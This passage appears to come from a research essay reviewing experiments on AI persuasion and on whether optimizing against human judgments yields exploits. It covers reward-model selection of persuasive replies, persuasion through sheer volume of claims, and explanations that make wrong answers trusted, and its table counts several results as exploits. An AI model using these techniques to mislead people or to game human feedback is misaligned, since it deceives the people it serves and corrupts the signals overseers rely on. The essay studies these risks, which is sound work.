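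The programming result has held up better, although about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward manipulation, and Carroll helped run the earlier experiments in which models learned to manipulate simulated users.

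### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained models to persuade, whereas Wen and colleagues did not intend to make their models misleading. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

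Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of learning from earlier conversations. First, they trained models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations, which produced no significant gain (0.26 points). Second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the language model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies and the reward model selected one.

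This second method raised the effect by 2.32 points for two open Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which is consistent with the 51% that Hackenburg and colleagues report as the largest gain from training. For models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

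At an average of nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. Those hours would cost about $170,000 at the $20 an hour Barnes assumed in her 2021 estimate, or about 0.2% of the $100 million she considered. The experiments don't show how much of the gain a smaller dataset would have produced.

A short instruction worked about as well as the reward model. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Finding the best of eight instructions required an experiment, but using it requires no training.

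It is hard to tell whether the reward model found an exploit, because political opinions have no correct answers to check against. The closest substitute is the accuracy of the factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points when the reward model chose the replies. Imitating successful conversations raised that share by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasion. Other changes lowered accuracy much more. For one version of GPT-4o, the facts-and-evidence instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. OpenAI's training also made a large difference. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained either version to count the human judgments.

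False claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their experiments, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

That total was the best predictor of persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps more relevant arguments, a better tone or an exploit. The experiments can't distinguish between these.

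Giving the models information about the person they were talking to, such as age, politics and earlier opinions, added just 0.43 points. So what worked on one person mostly worked on others, and an optimizer gained little by searching for individual weaknesses.

### Length and speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used no new human judgments to train or optimize their models. Import AI reported their finding that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. For political issues, the researchers gave commercial models the facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked best in 2025. That instruction came from earlier experiments, however, and developers had probably trained the models on human preferences.

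The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted an opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. They became 1.0 point more persuasive, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

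The AI lost its lead when it had to match a person's reply length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. With replies of about 55 words that took 92 seconds, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

This suggests that the AI's advantage depended on how much information it could deliver. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. If the AI had found a weakness it could exploit with a particular tone or phrase, it should have kept some of its advantage in short messages.

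But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging from the reported increase after coaching, the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. The restriction also changed both the length and the speed of replies. Long, instant replies may give people less chance to think of objections, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the claims.

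Volume could also be an exploit. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why more claims persuade more:

- Each claim adds a little support, as it should if the claim is true and relevant.
- More claims raise the chance that one of them will appeal to a particular person. In effect, the AI tries 37 arguments on one judge without having to know beforehand which will work.
- People treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. This would be an exploit much like length.

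Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that their partner had lied. These results fit the third explanation but don't rule out the others. If volume is an exploit, an optimizer could guess it without any queries, as Steyvers and colleagues guessed that length would impress people.

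The experiments also selected human persuaders, which is a kind of optimization. Before the main test, 1,154 ordinary people competed in a tournament of 9,475 conversations, and about the top tenth by estimated persuasiveness qualified. The qualifiers moved opinions by 7.2 points in the main test, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen people. The 2.5-point difference is close to the gain from the 2025 reward model, although practice and better pay may account for part of the difference.

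Most of the persuasion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had also persuaded people to give about 15p more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers had, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. As Barnes had feared, an optimizer trained on opinions reported just after a conversation learns mainly to produce short-lived effects.

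Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, partly because a full set, labelled with how far each conversation shifted an opinion, could be used to train persuasive models. Anyone who obtained such a set could start training without paying for new judgments.

### Explanations for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested misleading explanations in *When AI Persuades*. A language model wrote explanations for right and wrong answers to exam-style questions, using different combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Smaller models checked the explanations and scored how trustworthy they seemed, and the researchers removed the weakest. The optimization used no human judgments. Then 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7.

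In about 65% of ratings, people said the explanation was the main reason for their level of trust. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not significant. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

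Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed the explanation, whereas Fan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that had the same kinds of explanation. The main result from Fan and colleagues therefore shows that trust depended little on correctness. That could allow many exploits, but the result doesn't measure how much any particular style of explanation raises trust.

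Fan and colleagues rank the styles, and the most successful ones tended to sound like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations, statistics or formulas. For the top combination, wrong answers received 0.91 points more trust than right ones. But there were up to 126 combinations, so each received only about 50 ratings for wrong answers and 16 for right ones. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone would give the top one of 126 equally good combinations an apparent advantage of about 1.1 points. The general pattern may be real, but 8,200 ratings were too few to identify the best combination with confidence.

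The participants also adapted very little. Their trust in each answer depended mainly on the current explanation. A minority came to trust AI less, but average trust in AI was about the same after the experiment as before, even though three quarters of the answers had been wrong.

### Judgments and effects

None of these studies set out to measure how much better an optimizer gets at finding exploits as it receives more human judgments. To do that, researchers would have to train the same optimizer on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 judgments and test each version on new people. Wen and colleagues come closest, because they used two reward models for the same reading task. The model trained on 4.5 times as many judgments produced about the same increase in wrong answers accepted, but the two sets of judgments differed in kind and covered different questions, so the comparison can't isolate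 the effect of quantity.

The table lists the studies, including two earlier experiments with surrogates, by the number of human judgments used for optimization. The effects are measured on different scales, and each count is the number of judgments a study used, which may be more than it needed.

| Study and method | Human judgments used to optimize | Effect on people | Exploit or better argument? |
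|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, instructions only | 0 | 4.1 points ahead of coached debaters, 0.0 at human length and speed | Mostly volume of information, true or false |
| Fan and colleagues, explanations that other models checked | 0 | Trust of 4.53 in wrong answers and 4.59 in right ones, when people relied on the explanation | Room for exploits, but no clear measure of one |
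| Wen and colleagues, programming | 0, plus a pilot study | Accepted wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9% | Exploit |
| Li and Yin, manipulated explanations | 630 to 1,200 per task | Wider gaps in errors between groups in three of four tasks | Close to an exploit |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, ratings | 8,525 | Accepted wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% | Exploit, in a disputed setup |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, imitation | 9,270, picked from a larger set | 0.26 points, not significant | No clear gain |
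| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, tournament of human persuaders | 9,475 | 2.5 points above random people | Unknown |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, Chatbot Arena | 38,716 | Accepted wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2% | Exploit, in a disputed setup |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, choice between two squares | about 48,000 | People chose the target 70% of the time | Steered choices through rewards, not writing |
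| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, reward model | 56,283 | 2.32 points for Llama models, 0.63 for commercial ones | Unclear, with slightly less accurate claims for Llama models |
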